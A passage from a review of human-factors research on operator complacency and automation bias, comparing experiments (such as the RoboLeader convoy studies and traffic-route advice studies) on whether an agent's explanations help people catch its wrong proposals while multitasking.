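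Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, showed a weaker relationship. Participants memorised a series of letters while judging whether sentences made sense. In the second experiment, those who remembered more letters wrongly accepted fewer bad detours (p = .029), but remembering ten more letters was associated with only about 0.3 fewer errors. When the researchers instead split participants into high-scoring and low-scoring halves and compared their correct rejections, they found no reliable difference. Both analyses concern the same behaviour, since participants either wrongly accepted or correctly rejected each bad detour.

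Splitting people at the median discards a lot of information, so it could have missed a real effect. It groups someone who remembered 10 letters with someone who remembered 30, and separates people who remembered 30 and 32. But a result that depends on the method of analysis needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Other traits predicted route scores inconsistently across the two experiments. In the first, only a test of mentally rotating cubes predicted the scores. In the second, only a test of spatial orientation did, at the edge of significance. People who said they were good at controlling their attention did no better on the routes in the first experiment, but did slightly better in the second (p = .051).

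This is roughly what we would expect if many of the findings were due to chance. Each experiment had five measures of ability or attitude and many outcomes. Testing five traits against ten outcomes takes 50 tests, and at the usual threshold of .05, two or three will look significant even if no trait matters. Wright and colleagues checked the spatial, attention and memory measures against every outcome and reported the links that stood out, so readers can't easily tell how many tests found nothing. The route-score result for complacency potential would remain significant after a correction for a dozen tests, but not for 50.

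In the second experiment, Wright and colleagues report that low scorers on the complacency scale caught more bad detours than high scorers when the agent gave a reason, but not when it gave none. The comparison in the reason condition compared only five people with 15, so one or two unusual people could have produced much of the difference. The direct test of whether scale scores mattered more in some conditions than in others found no reliable effect.

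If complacency potential does affect performance, it complicates the main comparison. By chance, people in the second experiment's reason condition scored about four points higher on the scale than those in the no-reason condition. At the rate Wright and colleagues found, each of them would have made about one fewer correct route decision, which could have hidden a modest benefit from seeing the reason. Repeating the experiment with this one trait named in advance and the groups balanced on it could settle whether the trait affects performance and whether seeing the reason helps.

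## How other tasks compete for the operator's attention

People monitor automation far better when it is their only task. The convoy operators always had other tasks, so they may have accepted bad detours because they were paying attention to the cameras, whatever they thought of RoboLeader.

### Monitoring alone and monitoring while flying

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a desktop computer over four half-hour sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed either low or high throughout for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

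After about 20 minutes of monitoring automation alongside other tasks, people whose automation kept the same reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation's reliability kept changing. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability was steady, so the failures were easy enough to see.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later explained complacency mainly in terms of attention. When someone has several tasks, the manual ones stop if neglected but the automated one carries on, so it makes sense to move attention to the manual tasks. Usually nothing bad happens, which makes it seem safe to look at the automation even less. A failure could correct this impression, but only if the person notices it. Automation whose performance keeps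 changing may produce more noticeable failures, which would explain why it kept people alert.

On this account, people can become complacent without being lazy or naive. The review concludes that experts become complacent as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. The account also applies to automation bias, because a busy person can look at contrary evidence without thinking about it enough to change their decision.

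Distraction is common in real cockpits too. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes a 1996 analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents that aviation staff had reported to a US safety database. Failure to monitor was the most common error in situation awareness, and its most common cause was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common cause. This ranking agrees with the laboratory result but isn't conclusive, because people who file these reports may find it easier to admit to being busy than to being too trusting.

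People also hand more work to automation when they have more to do. Gawron reports an experiment by Victor Riley in which students had to classify characters as letters or numbers while keeping a marker on a target, and could let an automated system do the classifying. About 35% used the system under normal conditions and 50% when the workload was high. They didn't use it less after it failed, and a third of the pilots in a follow-up kept using it throughout a period of failure.

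### Which tasks get in each other's way

Some pairs of tasks interfere with each other more than others. In the prevailing theory, as Wang and Pinto describe it, people have several separate pools of mental resources. Seeing and hearing draw on different pools, as do spatial and verbal thinking, and so do perceiving, processing and acting. Performance falls when the tasks together overload any one pool. According to a rival theory, the bottleneck is choosing a response, because people can't choose two at once.

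The convoy operator's tasks are all visual, so they compete for visual attention. Finding threats on camera is mostly spatial, while reading the commander's messages and RoboLeader's explanation is verbal. If the theory of separate pools is right, a longer explanation should interfere more with reading the messages than with finding threats. That would be a problem because the messages contain the evidence against the bad detours. A spoken explanation might interfere less with reading, though the operator would still have to process both sets of words.

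The convoy explanations were only a few words long, so they probably added very little reading. A stronger test would use an agent that gave a paragraph of reasons for each detour.

### How often should the operator look?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. Nobody can look at everything all the time, so even an ideal observer will miss some failures. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that people looked less often than an ideal observer would have.

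A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose an operator steers a vehicle and occasionally glances at an automated gauge. Each glance costs one point, because the steering suffers. Each second that a failure goes unnoticed also costs one point. If the operator glances every *T* seconds, a failure will wait *T*/2 seconds on average before the operator sees it. With one failure every 200 seconds, the average cost per second is therefore

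1/*T* + *T*/400.

The first term falls and the second rises as the operator glances less often. The total is lowest when *T* is 20 seconds. If the gauge is four times as reliable, with one failure every 800 seconds, the second term becomes *T*/1600 and the best interval is 40 seconds.

| Seconds between glances | Points lost per minute, one failure every 200 s | Points lost per minute, one failure every 800 s | Failures seen within 10 s |
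|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 100% |
| 20 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 50% |
| 40 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 80 | 12.8 | 3.8 | 12.5% |

Suppose an experimenter counts a failure as detected only if the operator sees it within ten seconds. An ideal operator will then detect half the failures of the less reliable gauge and a quarter of the failures of the more reliable one. Both scores result from ideal monitoring, although the lower one looks like complacency. An operator who caught every failure would be checking the gauges too often.

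How often an operator should check the automation depends on how much worse it is to miss a failure than to steer badly, and experimenters often leave participants to guess this. If a participant thinks steering matters most and the experimenter cares most about failures, they will disagree about how much checking is enough. A plane crash is much worse than a few points of steering error, so the best interval between checks in a real cockpit could be very short.

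Moray and Inagaki's objection weakens some of the evidence from 1993 more than the rest. When monitoring is the only task, looking at the automation takes no attention from other work, so an ideal observer would look constantly and catch nearly everything. The large improvement in that condition is therefore what we would expect from people who divide their attention sensibly. The difference between steady and changing automation is harder to explain this way, because the changing automation alternated between the same low and high levels and so needed roughly as much monitoring on average. An ideal observer might look somewhat more often to check the current level, but it isn't obvious that this would make a substantial difference.

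In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) calculated an optimal strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task and compared it with data from earlier experiments. In their model, unlike in the example above, the best strategy didn't depend on how reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation looked in a less efficient pattern than the optimal strategy, but their monitoring became more efficient with time. They argue that this improvement doesn't fit complacency, which should make monitoring worse as people get used to a reliable system.

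This is a good argument against the idea that these people gradually stopped bothering to check, but it doesn't show that they checked enough. Someone can start with far too little checking and improve without ever reaching an adequate level. An inefficient pattern can also mean looking at the wrong times, or even too often, so inefficiency alone doesn't show whether someone is complacent.

If people who monitor badly are just putting their attention where it is most useful, they should do better at something else. Gawron describes a 2001 experiment by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students monitored an automated system while steering and managing fuel by hand. Students with high scores for complacency potential did worse at both monitoring and steering. Their scores also correlated strongly with proneness to boredom (0.60) and with everyday lapses of attention, such as failing to notice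 signposts (0.71). These students don't seem to have shifted their attention to where it was more useful. They may have been less attentive to everything, in which case "complacency potential" is a slightly misleading name for what the scale measures.

### Recording what people check

The most direct answer to Moray and Inagaki is to record what people check before they accept advice. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Their 24 participants supervised a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. For each diagnosis, the researchers compared the information a person needed to verify it with the information the person looked at.

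This measure has two advantages over counting wrong acceptances. It includes a standard for how much checking is enough, and it can detect complacency even when the aid is right, such as when a person accepts a correct diagnosis without looking at anything.

Participants generally checked the aid's diagnoses less than they should have. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, the participants who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. Some who checked too little still avoided the error, so complacency made it more likely but not inevitable. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more than the others, but the training did not eliminate complacency.

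Only 24 people took part and few of them made the error, so the link between checking and errors is based on a handful of cases. Recording which readings people open is still much better suited to the question than counting errors. But it doesn't show whether people understood what they looked at, and someone who opens every relevant reading out of habit will get a perfect score.

The convoy experiments have no equivalent measure, because the commander's messages appeared on the screen and operators didn't have to click to read them. Gaze tracking, which the researchers tried in the separate analysis, can partly make up for this. The best measure would be whether each operator looked at the message that contradicted the proposal. If operators who were given no reason had read those messages as often as everyone else, they would have wrongly accepted proposals because they failed to connect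 two facts, not because they failed to check.

### What happened to the convoy operators' other tasks

Wright and colleagues predicted that explanations would take attention away from the cameras, so that people would find fewer threats as the agent told them more. They also expected explanations to increase workload. The first experiment supports neither prediction.

| Average per person, first experiment | No reason | Reason | Reason plus age |
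|---|---|---|---|
| Threats found | 44.45 | 45.05 | 44.75 |
| False alarms | 20.80 | 16.35 | 17.30 |
| Situation awareness: perception | 1.35 | 0.10 | 3.85 |
| Situation awareness: understanding | 11.40 | 13.15 | 11.20 |
| Situation awareness: projection | 1.90 | 3.85 | 6.15 |
| Mental demand | 74.75 | 79.75 | 72.50 |
| Time pressure | 55.50 | 61.75 | 45.75 |
| Frustration | 49.25 | 48.50 | 34.00 |
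| Pupil diameter (mm) | 3.71 | 3.56 | 3.46 |
| Length of each fixation (ms) | 265 | 289 | 266 |
| Number of fixations | 4,895 | 4,810 | 5,077 |

The three groups found almost exactly the same number of threats on the cameras. This is encouraging, because the people who saw the reason made far fewer wrong acceptances, apparently without finding fewer threats. But individuals varied widely, from 11 threats to 69. With 20 people per group, the data are compatible with a true loss of about seven threats, or roughly one in six, which would matter to a soldier.

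People who saw the reason also raised fewer false alarms than people who got none (p = .033). The researchers suggest that the explanation let people be stricter about what they counted as a threat. The signal detection figures weakly support this, since people became slightly more cautious about reporting threats while their ability to tell threats from civilians and friendly soldiers barely changed. Knowing the reason for a detour may have left them more attention for the cameras. However, the difference in caution could easily be chance (p = .094), and the false alarm result is one of many comparisons.

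### What the questions and the eye tracker add

To measure situation awareness, the researchers sent operators 18 questions in each mission, disguised as requests from the commander. Six were about things the operators had passed, six about the reasons for their choices, and six about what would happen to the convoy next. Some operators scored below zero, so the scoring must have subtracted points for wrong answers.

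If a reason works by helping people understand the situation, it should have raised their understanding scores. The scores were a little higher in the reason condition, but not reliably so, even though people in that condition rejected many more bad detours. The experiment may have been too small to detect the improvement. Or the reason may have helped people see which message mattered for the decision in front of them, without giving them a better picture of the mission as a whole.

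People's scores for projecting what would happen next rose across the three conditions, a trend that was just significant (p = .041), although the researchers had expected showing the age of the information to lower them. The group that saw the age therefore seems to have been at least as aware of its surroundings as the others. It still accepted more than twice as many bad detours as the group that saw only the reason, so general awareness evidently isn't enough to catch a specific mistake.

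The questions used to measure awareness also added to the workload and could distract operators. Operators had to answer 54 of them over the three missions, and together with the other messages, this meant a message arrived about every 30 seconds. Being asked about the road ahead may also have prompted operators to think about it, which could have improved the awareness being measured.

The workload results are hard to interpret, and the researchers describe them differently in different publications. In their 2016 conference paper, Wright and colleagues say that overall workload ratings fell slightly as the agent revealed more, and that the eye measures did not match the ratings. In the Army report, they find the highest ratings in the reason condition and no significant differences in any of the eye measures. The group that saw the age of the information reported less frustration and time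 pressure, but these differences don't meet the strict threshold the researchers set for testing six kinds of workload at once.

Wang and Pinto note that different measures of workload often disagree, and they cite evidence that too little work can harm performance. Participants rated their workload only once, at the end, so their ratings might not reflect a few very busy moments in an otherwise quiet hour and a half.

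The eye measures in the table have a similar problem. The researchers averaged them over whole missions, although the moments that mattered were those around the 18 decisions. Longer fixations can also indicate either deeper thought or daydreaming, and only daydreaming would suggest complacency.

In the second experiment, people found fewer threats in the reason-plus-age condition, which hints that explanations can compete with the cameras for attention. The agent's messages were longer in that condition, so people had more to read. Wright and colleagues also report that performance was worse and decision times were shorter when the messages included the age of the information. If people had been neglecting the routes to concentrate on the cameras, they should have found more threats. The lower count fits overload better, although a general loss of effort could also explain it.

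### A multitasking test with a pause in it

The convoy operators were busy, but not while they were deciding whether to accept RoboLeader's proposal. The proposal appeared while the convoy was moving, and the operator had 15 seconds to acknowledge it. Once the operator acknowledged it, the simulation paused until they accepted or refused, so no new threats could pass by on the cameras in the meantime.

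This makes the decision itself much easier than it would be in a real vehicle. An operator who acknowledged the proposal at once could think about it for as long as they liked without neglecting other tasks. They could also reread the commander's earlier messages if these were still on the screen. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, operators then had almost no excuse for not checking, because checking took almost no time away from other tasks and the advice was wrong a third of the time.

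Other tasks could still interfere before the pause. In each mission, the commander sent messages meant for other units as well as 12 updates, only two of which gave grounds for overruling RoboLeader. Operators had to read all of these while looking for threats, and remember the relevant ones until the proposal arrived. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether people take in and remember information while they are busy, and provides less evidence about whether they would stop to check a proposal while another task demanded their attention.

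The pause could have made the agent's reason seem more or less helpful than it would be in a moving convoy. Without the pause, people might not have had time to read the reason, which would make the benefit smaller. But people who got no reason would also have had less time to search for the relevant message, so a short pointer such as "Dense Fog ahead" might have helped even more. Repeating the first experiment without the pause would show which effect is larger, and it would take fairly little extra work.

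The researchers also gave every participant the same tasks. Without a group that only chose routes, they can't show that the cameras and messages caused any of the wrong acceptances. The 1993 experiments included such a comparison, which produced their most informative result.

### An agent that was wrong too often

RoboLeader's poor reliability also limits what the convoy experiment shows about complacency, which researchers expect most when automation is nearly always right. RoboLeader made two bad proposals in every half-hour mission, which gave operators who noticed them good reason to stay alert. The experiment may therefore underestimate how complacent people would become with a better agent. It may also overestimate how much giving reasons would help, because people who rarely see a mistake might stop reading the reasons.

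However, people who got no reason accepted more than half of the bad proposals even from this agent. The agent would have seemed perfect to an operator who missed all the commander's clues.

Using an unreliable agent gives researchers enough bad proposals to study. The 60 participants made 1,080 decisions, so if RoboLeader had been wrong once in 100 proposals, the experiment would have included only about 11 bad proposals, fewer than four per condition. Researchers can instead give each participant a long run of good advice and a single bad proposal near the end. Each participant then contributes only one yes or no, so the experiment needs many more people.

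RoboLeader was also equally unreliable in every mission, and constant reliability led to poor monitoring in the 1993 study. If it had the same effect here, operators should have accepted more bad detours as the session went on. The researchers varied the order of the missions between participants, so they could check this by comparing each person's first, second and third missions.

### Varying the workload and the priorities

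Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025), in *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*, varied the competing demands directly, which the convoy researchers did not. Thirty people controlled simulated drones while doing several tasks, one of them with help from an AI system that could give basic explanations of what it perceived. Every participant worked under low, medium and high workload, and the task with AI support had high priority in some conditions and low priority in others.

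As the workload rose, people did worse on the task with AI support and relied more on the AI, especially when that task had a low priority. Alami and colleagues consider some of this reliance sensible, since letting the AI's alerts guide them freed people for other work. But people also came to over-rely on the AI, verifying fewer alerts even though many were false.

Only the priority of the task significantly affected how much people used the explanations; workload did not. Busy people verified less without clearly consulting the explanations less, which suggests that looking at an explanation is different from checking the advice. Thirty people may be too few to reveal a modest effect of workload on the use of explanations, and information about what an AI perceives may be less useful for checking than a reason like RoboLeader's. Still, a designer who counted how often users opened the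 explanations could easily have missed the decline in checking.

The effect of priority also fits the attentional account better than an account based on trust, since telling people that a task matters less doesn't make the AI more trustworthy. *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust* (Sato, Islam and colleagues, 2022) starts from a related earlier finding that when other work becomes more demanding, people look less often at a secondary task with imperfect automation and also report trusting that automation less. If trust controlled how often people look, lower trust should have made them look more often.

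Training may help people use explanations under these conditions. *Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments* (Alami, 2024), a dissertation from the same research group, reports that training reduced blind reliance on an AI's recommendations. Training built into the explanations as people worked could be as effective as a traditional guided course. The convoy operators trained on their tasks for about an hour and a half and had to score 90% on a test before they began, but learning to operate a display doesn't necessarily give people practice in catching its mistakes.

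## Whether reasons help in other monitoring experiments

In the first convoy experiment, people who saw RoboLeader's reason accepted about a third as many bad detours as people who saw none. In the second, the two groups hardly differed. Experiments with other agents have also had mixed results. Operators often made better choices when an agent showed its reasoning, but in the experiment most like the convoy task, people who got reasons accepted more bad advice than people who got none.

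### Picking plans for a team of vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had students defend a simulated military base with uncrewed land, air and sea vehicles. An agent proposed plans based on the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and the student reviewed them and picked one. The most basic display showed only the plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also added the predicted outcome and how uncertain it was.

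The students made better choices as the display revealed more. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, reports that they accepted more of the right proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones, so they were judging the plans better and not just becoming more suspicious. They took no longer to decide and didn't report a heavier workload.

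Their trust in the agent also rose. In the first convoy experiment, however, the group that monitored best gave the lowest trust ratings, so better decisions can apparently go with either higher or lower trust.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, repeated the experiment with a modified display and separated the agent's uncertainty from its predictions. Students again did best when they saw everything, including the uncertainty, but this time they took longer. Every display included the agent's reasoning, so the results can't show whether giving a reason is better than giving none. They do show that information about how much to doubt the agent can help, although the age of RoboLeader's reports did not. This may be because this agent stated its uncertainty, while RoboLeader's operators had to work out what a "1" implied.

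These two experiments aren't fully independent of the convoy work, since Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes took part in all of these studies. The students' job was also easier in one respect, because choosing between plans was their main task and they had no camera feeds to search.

Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has run a more independent series of experiments, in which students choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports one in which students who saw the reasoning behind the automated recommendations accepted more good advice but did not catch more bad advice.

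*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether the extra information helps because it explains a recommendation or simply because it's useful. In the study, 142 students each completed 120 missions, half with a recommendation and half without. The right vehicle for a mission depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily an enemy could spot it, and local conditions such as traffic. One group saw only this raw information. A second group also saw bar charts of the scores the system had calculated for each vehicle. A third saw the same charts with the calculations shown, so a student could notice if the system had left out the traffic.

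The system recommended the right vehicle 82.5% of the time, so a student who always agreed would have been right just as often. With recommendations, students who saw the charts chose correctly 91% of the time, significantly more often than those who didn't see them (*d* = 0.50). A difference of this size means that a randomly chosen student with the charts would do better than a randomly chosen student without them about 64% of the time. The charts brought no reliable improvement when there were no recommendations.

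Gegoff and colleagues directly tested whether the benefit of explanations differed between the two kinds of missions and found no reliable difference (p = .28). The benefit was significant in only one kind, but it may well be the same size in both, so these results don't establish that explanations help only when there is a recommendation to explain.

The design also makes it hard to tell whether the charts alone helped. After each mission, students who had seen the charts had three seconds to say whether the system's information was accurate, and then learned whether they were right. The other group watched a blank screen. Answering that question 120 times with feedback may itself have taught students to check the information. RoboLeader's operators might also have caught more mistakes if they had had to judge each reason before deciding. Giving students the charts without the question would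 show whether the charts help on their own.

The main result is a gain in overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether students accepted fewer wrong recommendations. The gain could have come mostly from accepting more right ones, as it did in the earlier experiment.

Gegoff and colleagues had worried that a recommendation would discourage people from examining the information behind it. Students correctly judged whether the information was accurate 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one (p = .04). The difference may be real, but it is too small to matter to a designer.

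Students whose charts included the working made correct decisions in about 16 seconds, compared with 20 for those who saw only the scores, and they reported a lower workload. So more information doesn't necessarily take more effort to use. Showing people a calculation saves them work if they would otherwise have to reconstruct it in their heads.

### Route advice that people judged worse with reasons

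Harbarth, Gößwein and colleagues (2024), in *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations*, reused the convoy's route task and got the opposite result. They showed 90 people 19 traffic maps online and asked them to choose the faster route on each. Each map had an original route, an alternative that an AI supposedly recommended, and labels for disruptions such as accidents. There was no AI, and the researchers had prepared all the recommendations in advance.

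Fifteen recommendations were right. The other four were wrong because the disruption wasn't on the original route, so no detour was needed. Half the experiment's design therefore matched the convoy experiment's, in which a system also warned of a hazard that didn't matter and other information on the screen showed that it didn't. One group got only the recommendation, while the other also got the type of disruption and the purpose of the change, such as avoiding a traffic jam.

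The typical person who was given reasons followed two of the four wrong recommendations, while the typical person who wasn't followed one. The researchers had expected the reasons to help people notice mistakes. The difference is large (p < .001, *r* = .53). A randomly chosen person from the group with reasons would have followed more wrong advice than one from the group without them about three times in four, counting ties as half.

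People given reasons got worse at telling right advice from wrong, rather than simply agreeing more often. They followed about 25 percentage points more of the wrong advice and about five points less of the right advice.

| | First convoy experiment | Harbarth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60, in three groups | 90, in two groups |
| Wrong proposals | 6 of 18 | 4 of 19 |
| Other tasks | Finding threats, reading messages, answering questions | None |
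| Time to decide | Unlimited once the simulation paused | Unlimited, but with instructions to be quick |
| Preparation | About an hour and a half of training, then a test | Instructions and one example |
| Evidence against wrong advice | An earlier message from the commander | The position of the disruption on the map |
| Wrong advice followed without a reason | 54% (average) | 25% (median) |
| Wrong advice followed with a reason | 19% (average) | 50% (median) |

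The measure is essentially the same in both experiments, so it can't explain the conflict. It also has the same weakness, because Harbarth and colleagues didn't record whether people looked at the map.

The most plausible explanation is that the reasons directed people to the evidence in one experiment and away from it in the other. From RoboLeader's "Dense Fog ahead", the operator knew which of the commander's messages to recall. On the traffic maps, people needed to know where the accident was, and the reason "accident" didn't include the location. People given that reason could accept it without checking the map, whereas people given no reason had to look at the map to see why the AI suggested a change, and might then notice that the accident was on another road.

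Harbarth and colleagues similarly suggest that details about the type of disruption may have drawn attention from its location, particularly as the text was some distance from the map. They also suggest that a concrete cause made the recommendation seem more plausible, or that people follow advice more readily when it comes with any explanation at all. They didn't measure attention, so they can't tell which of these possibilities is right.

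The second convoy experiment offers some support for this explanation. Its map already showed the hazards on both roads, and adding the reason made almost no difference. Reasons may be most useful when people would otherwise struggle to find the relevant information. But the reasons did no harm in that experiment, so the fact that people didn't need them can't fully explain the result with the traffic maps.

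The lack of other tasks in Harbarth's experiment could also matter. The convoy operators had a great deal to read and remember, so a pointer to the right topic helped them a lot. Harbarth's participants could give each map their full attention, which left less for a reason to improve. This explains why reasons might not have helped, but not why they did harm. To explain the harm, we have to assume that people used the reason as a shortcut. This is plausible because they were unpaid volunteers, told to decide quickly, who finished in about 14 minutes on average. If they did take a shortcut, those with reasons should have decided faster on the maps with wrong advice.

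The result rests on only four wrong recommendations, which everyone saw in the same order. If one of them came with an unusually convincing reason, that one could have moved the score by as much as 25 points. Testing more maps would show how much the effect depends on the particular ones used.

The main explanation would be fairly easy to test. An experiment could give some participants the type of disruption ("accident") and others its location as well ("accident on the northern road"), and have half of each group do a second task. If giving the location reduces wrong acceptances and giving only the type increases them, it matters whether the reason names the thing people need to check. If both increase wrong acceptances only when people have no second task, workload is the more important difference.

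The questionnaires did not detect the problem. Participants who got reasons accepted more of the AI's mistakes, but afterwards said they were less inclined to hand work over to it. Across the whole sample, scores on neither part of the complacency questionnaire correlated with following wrong advice, and 88% of people said they hadn't trusted the AI blindly.

People who considered the AI useful did follow more wrong advice, but only if they got reasons. Harbarth and colleagues suggest that reasons make people complacent if they already expect a system to perform well. However, participants rated the AI's usefulness after the task, so following its advice may have led them to rate it as more useful. The trust ratings in the convoy experiment have the same problem.

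### Watching an agent without approving its decisions

Some experiments are closer to the convoy task because people monitor an agent while doing something else, but the agent makes no proposals for them to accept or refuse. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes one by Selkowitz and colleagues from 2017. Participants looked for threats in a simulated environment while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Each person used four displays. The first showed the robot's current state and goals, the second added its main reason for acting, the third added its predictions, and the fourth added its uncertainty.

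Adding the predictions modestly improved people's understanding of why the robot acted as it did, their ability to foresee what it would do next, and their trust in it. The reported gains came from the predictions, not from the reason alone. Showing the uncertainty brought no further improvement. Workload stayed about the same throughout, which is encouraging for adding explanations to a busy operator's screen. But the experiment doesn't show whether people who understood the robot better would have stopped it from making a mistake.

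*Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human–Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020) used the same kind of robot and also varied its reliability. Some participants saw deeper reasons behind the information on the robot's display, but van de Merwe and colleagues report that this didn't improve their situation awareness. Participants again only monitored the robot and never had to intervene, which is unfortunate because neither convoy experiment varied the agent's reliability.

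Research on automated cars has similar limits. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, showed 340 people online videos of a car doing something unexpected, such as stopping abruptly. A control group got no explanation. Some of the other participants learned only what the car had detected ("Running pedestrian detected"). Others also learned what this implied (the pedestrian intends to cross), and the rest learned both of these and what might happen ("90% risk of hitting a pedestrian"). These three kinds of information correspond to Endsley's levels of perception, understanding and projection. Everyone who got explanations read them, and half also heard them.

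All three kinds of explanation improved people's answers to questions about the situation by about the same amount. People who were told what the car had detected and how it interpreted this trusted it more than people who got no explanation (p = .011), people who were told only what it had detected (p = .036) and people who were also told its prediction (p = .047). But the kind of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in trust.

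The group with the highest trust also reported a higher workload than those who got no explanation or only the first part. Avetisyan and colleagues think these people were working to interpret what they read. That seems reasonable, though it doesn't explain why people who also got the prediction, and so had even more to interpret, reported no higher workload than the control group. The researchers suspect this has something to do with the design. Participants rated their workload only once, after all six videos, so the pattern could easily be noise.

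Trust was highest here with a moderate amount of information, whereas in the first convoy experiment it was lowest with a moderate amount. The two results needn't conflict, because in both cases the explanations moved trust in the direction the agent deserved. The car had a good reason for each of its odd manoeuvres, so explaining them should have raised people's opinion of it. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, and its reasons helped people see that.

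But participants in the driving experiment didn't have to decide whether to take over, and they had no other task. A driver who trusts a car that explains itself well may be less likely to notice when an explanation is wrong. Avetisyan and colleagues cite a 2015 simulator study by Koo and colleagues that did measure driving. People drove most safely when the car explained both what it was doing and why, although this combination was also the most demanding. When the car said only what it was doing, they drove worse, because they tried to take back control without understanding why it was acting that way. This is evidence that reasons can improve what people do as well as how they feel, at least when the car is right.

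### What the reviews conclude

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed experiments published between 2000 and the start of 2021 and found 17 that compared different amounts of transparency in safety-critical work. They conclude that transparency shows promise for improving situation awareness and performance, without adding to mental workload, when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it. The evidence is weaker for people who only monitor.

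The review doesn't give an average effect size, which would be hard to interpret because the experiments had between 10 and 176 participants and measured quite different things. Most used students or other people with no experience of the job. Only six asked people to respond to proposals, as the convoy experiments did, and the review reports right acceptances and right rejections separately for just one of these, the study by Mercado and colleagues. The review doesn't describe the convoy task, so its favourable conclusion doesn't depend on Wright's results, but it provides little evidence about wrong acceptances.

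Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear power plant operators. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components. Operators reported a lower workload, responded faster and detected more problems. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, in which the system showed what had failed and why.

In the third experiment, an agent ran a start-up of the whole plant, and some operators got separate displays of its current and past activities. These operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant and verified less of the system's information. Because they missed more problems as well as verifying less, the displays seem to have made them complacent or drawn their attention away from the plant, rather than just saving them unnecessary work.

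This experiment comes closer than most to measuring complacency itself, because it counted checks as well as mistakes. It also suggests that where an explanation appears can matter, because a display next to a valve keeps the operator looking at the valve, while a separate display about the agent gives the operator somewhere else to look. This is only a guess, since the experiments also differed in the kind of automation.

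Later summaries are similar. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore and colleagues say that narrative reviews and meta-analyses associate transparency with more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or a heavier workload. But Gegoff and colleagues warn that transparency can also make people more inclined to agree with the automation, and that in some studies this led people to reject less of its wrong advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* likewise says that transparency typically makes use more accurate, but that some studies found no benefit or a harmful bias towards agreement.

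These statements are compatible, because most of an agent's advice is usually right. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time. Without explanations, people accept 85% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice, so they make the correct decision in

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 82.5% of cases.

With explanations, they accept 95% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. Now they are correct in

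0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 89.5% of cases.

Overall accuracy has gone up by seven points, although people accept 50% more of the agent's mistakes. That's a good trade when choosing a delivery route, but a terrible one for an operator whose job is to catch the rare disastrous mistake. A meta-analysis of accuracy could therefore find a solid benefit from explanations that make complacency worse.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews the same literature and calls the evidence on transparency "promising but incomplete". It warns that explanations can increase over-reliance when they are hard to process or merely make the advice seem more plausible. The second danger best fits the traffic maps, where the explanations were only a few words long.

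### Where the pattern repeats

The table leaves out experiments in which people made no decisions about an agent's advice. "Explanation" means a reason, or a fuller display of how the agent reached its advice.

| Experiment | People and reliability | Separate task? | Wrong advice accepted, with more explanation | Right advice rejected, with more explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues, first convoy experiment | 60 people, right 67% | Yes | Much less | No reliable change |
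| Wright and colleagues, second convoy experiment | 60 people, right 67% | Yes | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Mercado and colleagues | Students choosing plans for several vehicles | No | Less | Less |
| Stowers and colleagues | Students on a similar task; all saw reasons | No | More correct choices overall | More correct choices overall |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 131 students, right 75% | No | No reliable change | Less |
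| Gegoff and colleagues | 142 students, right 82.5% | No | More correct choices overall | More correct choices overall |
| Harbarth and colleagues | 90 people, right 79% | No | Much more | Slightly more |

People tend to make better decisions overall when an agent explains its reasoning, a result found by at least two research groups and with several displays. There is much less support for the narrower claim that reasons make people accept fewer of the agent's mistakes. Mercado's results agree with this claim, but those of Tatasciore and colleagues and the second convoy experiment don't, and Harbarth's suggest that reasons make people accept more mistakes.

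The harm from adding the age of the information did not recur in the other vehicle experiments. Students did best with the fullest displays in Mercado's and Stowers's studies, and in Gegoff's the fullest display was quicker to use than the simpler one. A moderate amount of explanation is probably not best as a general rule.

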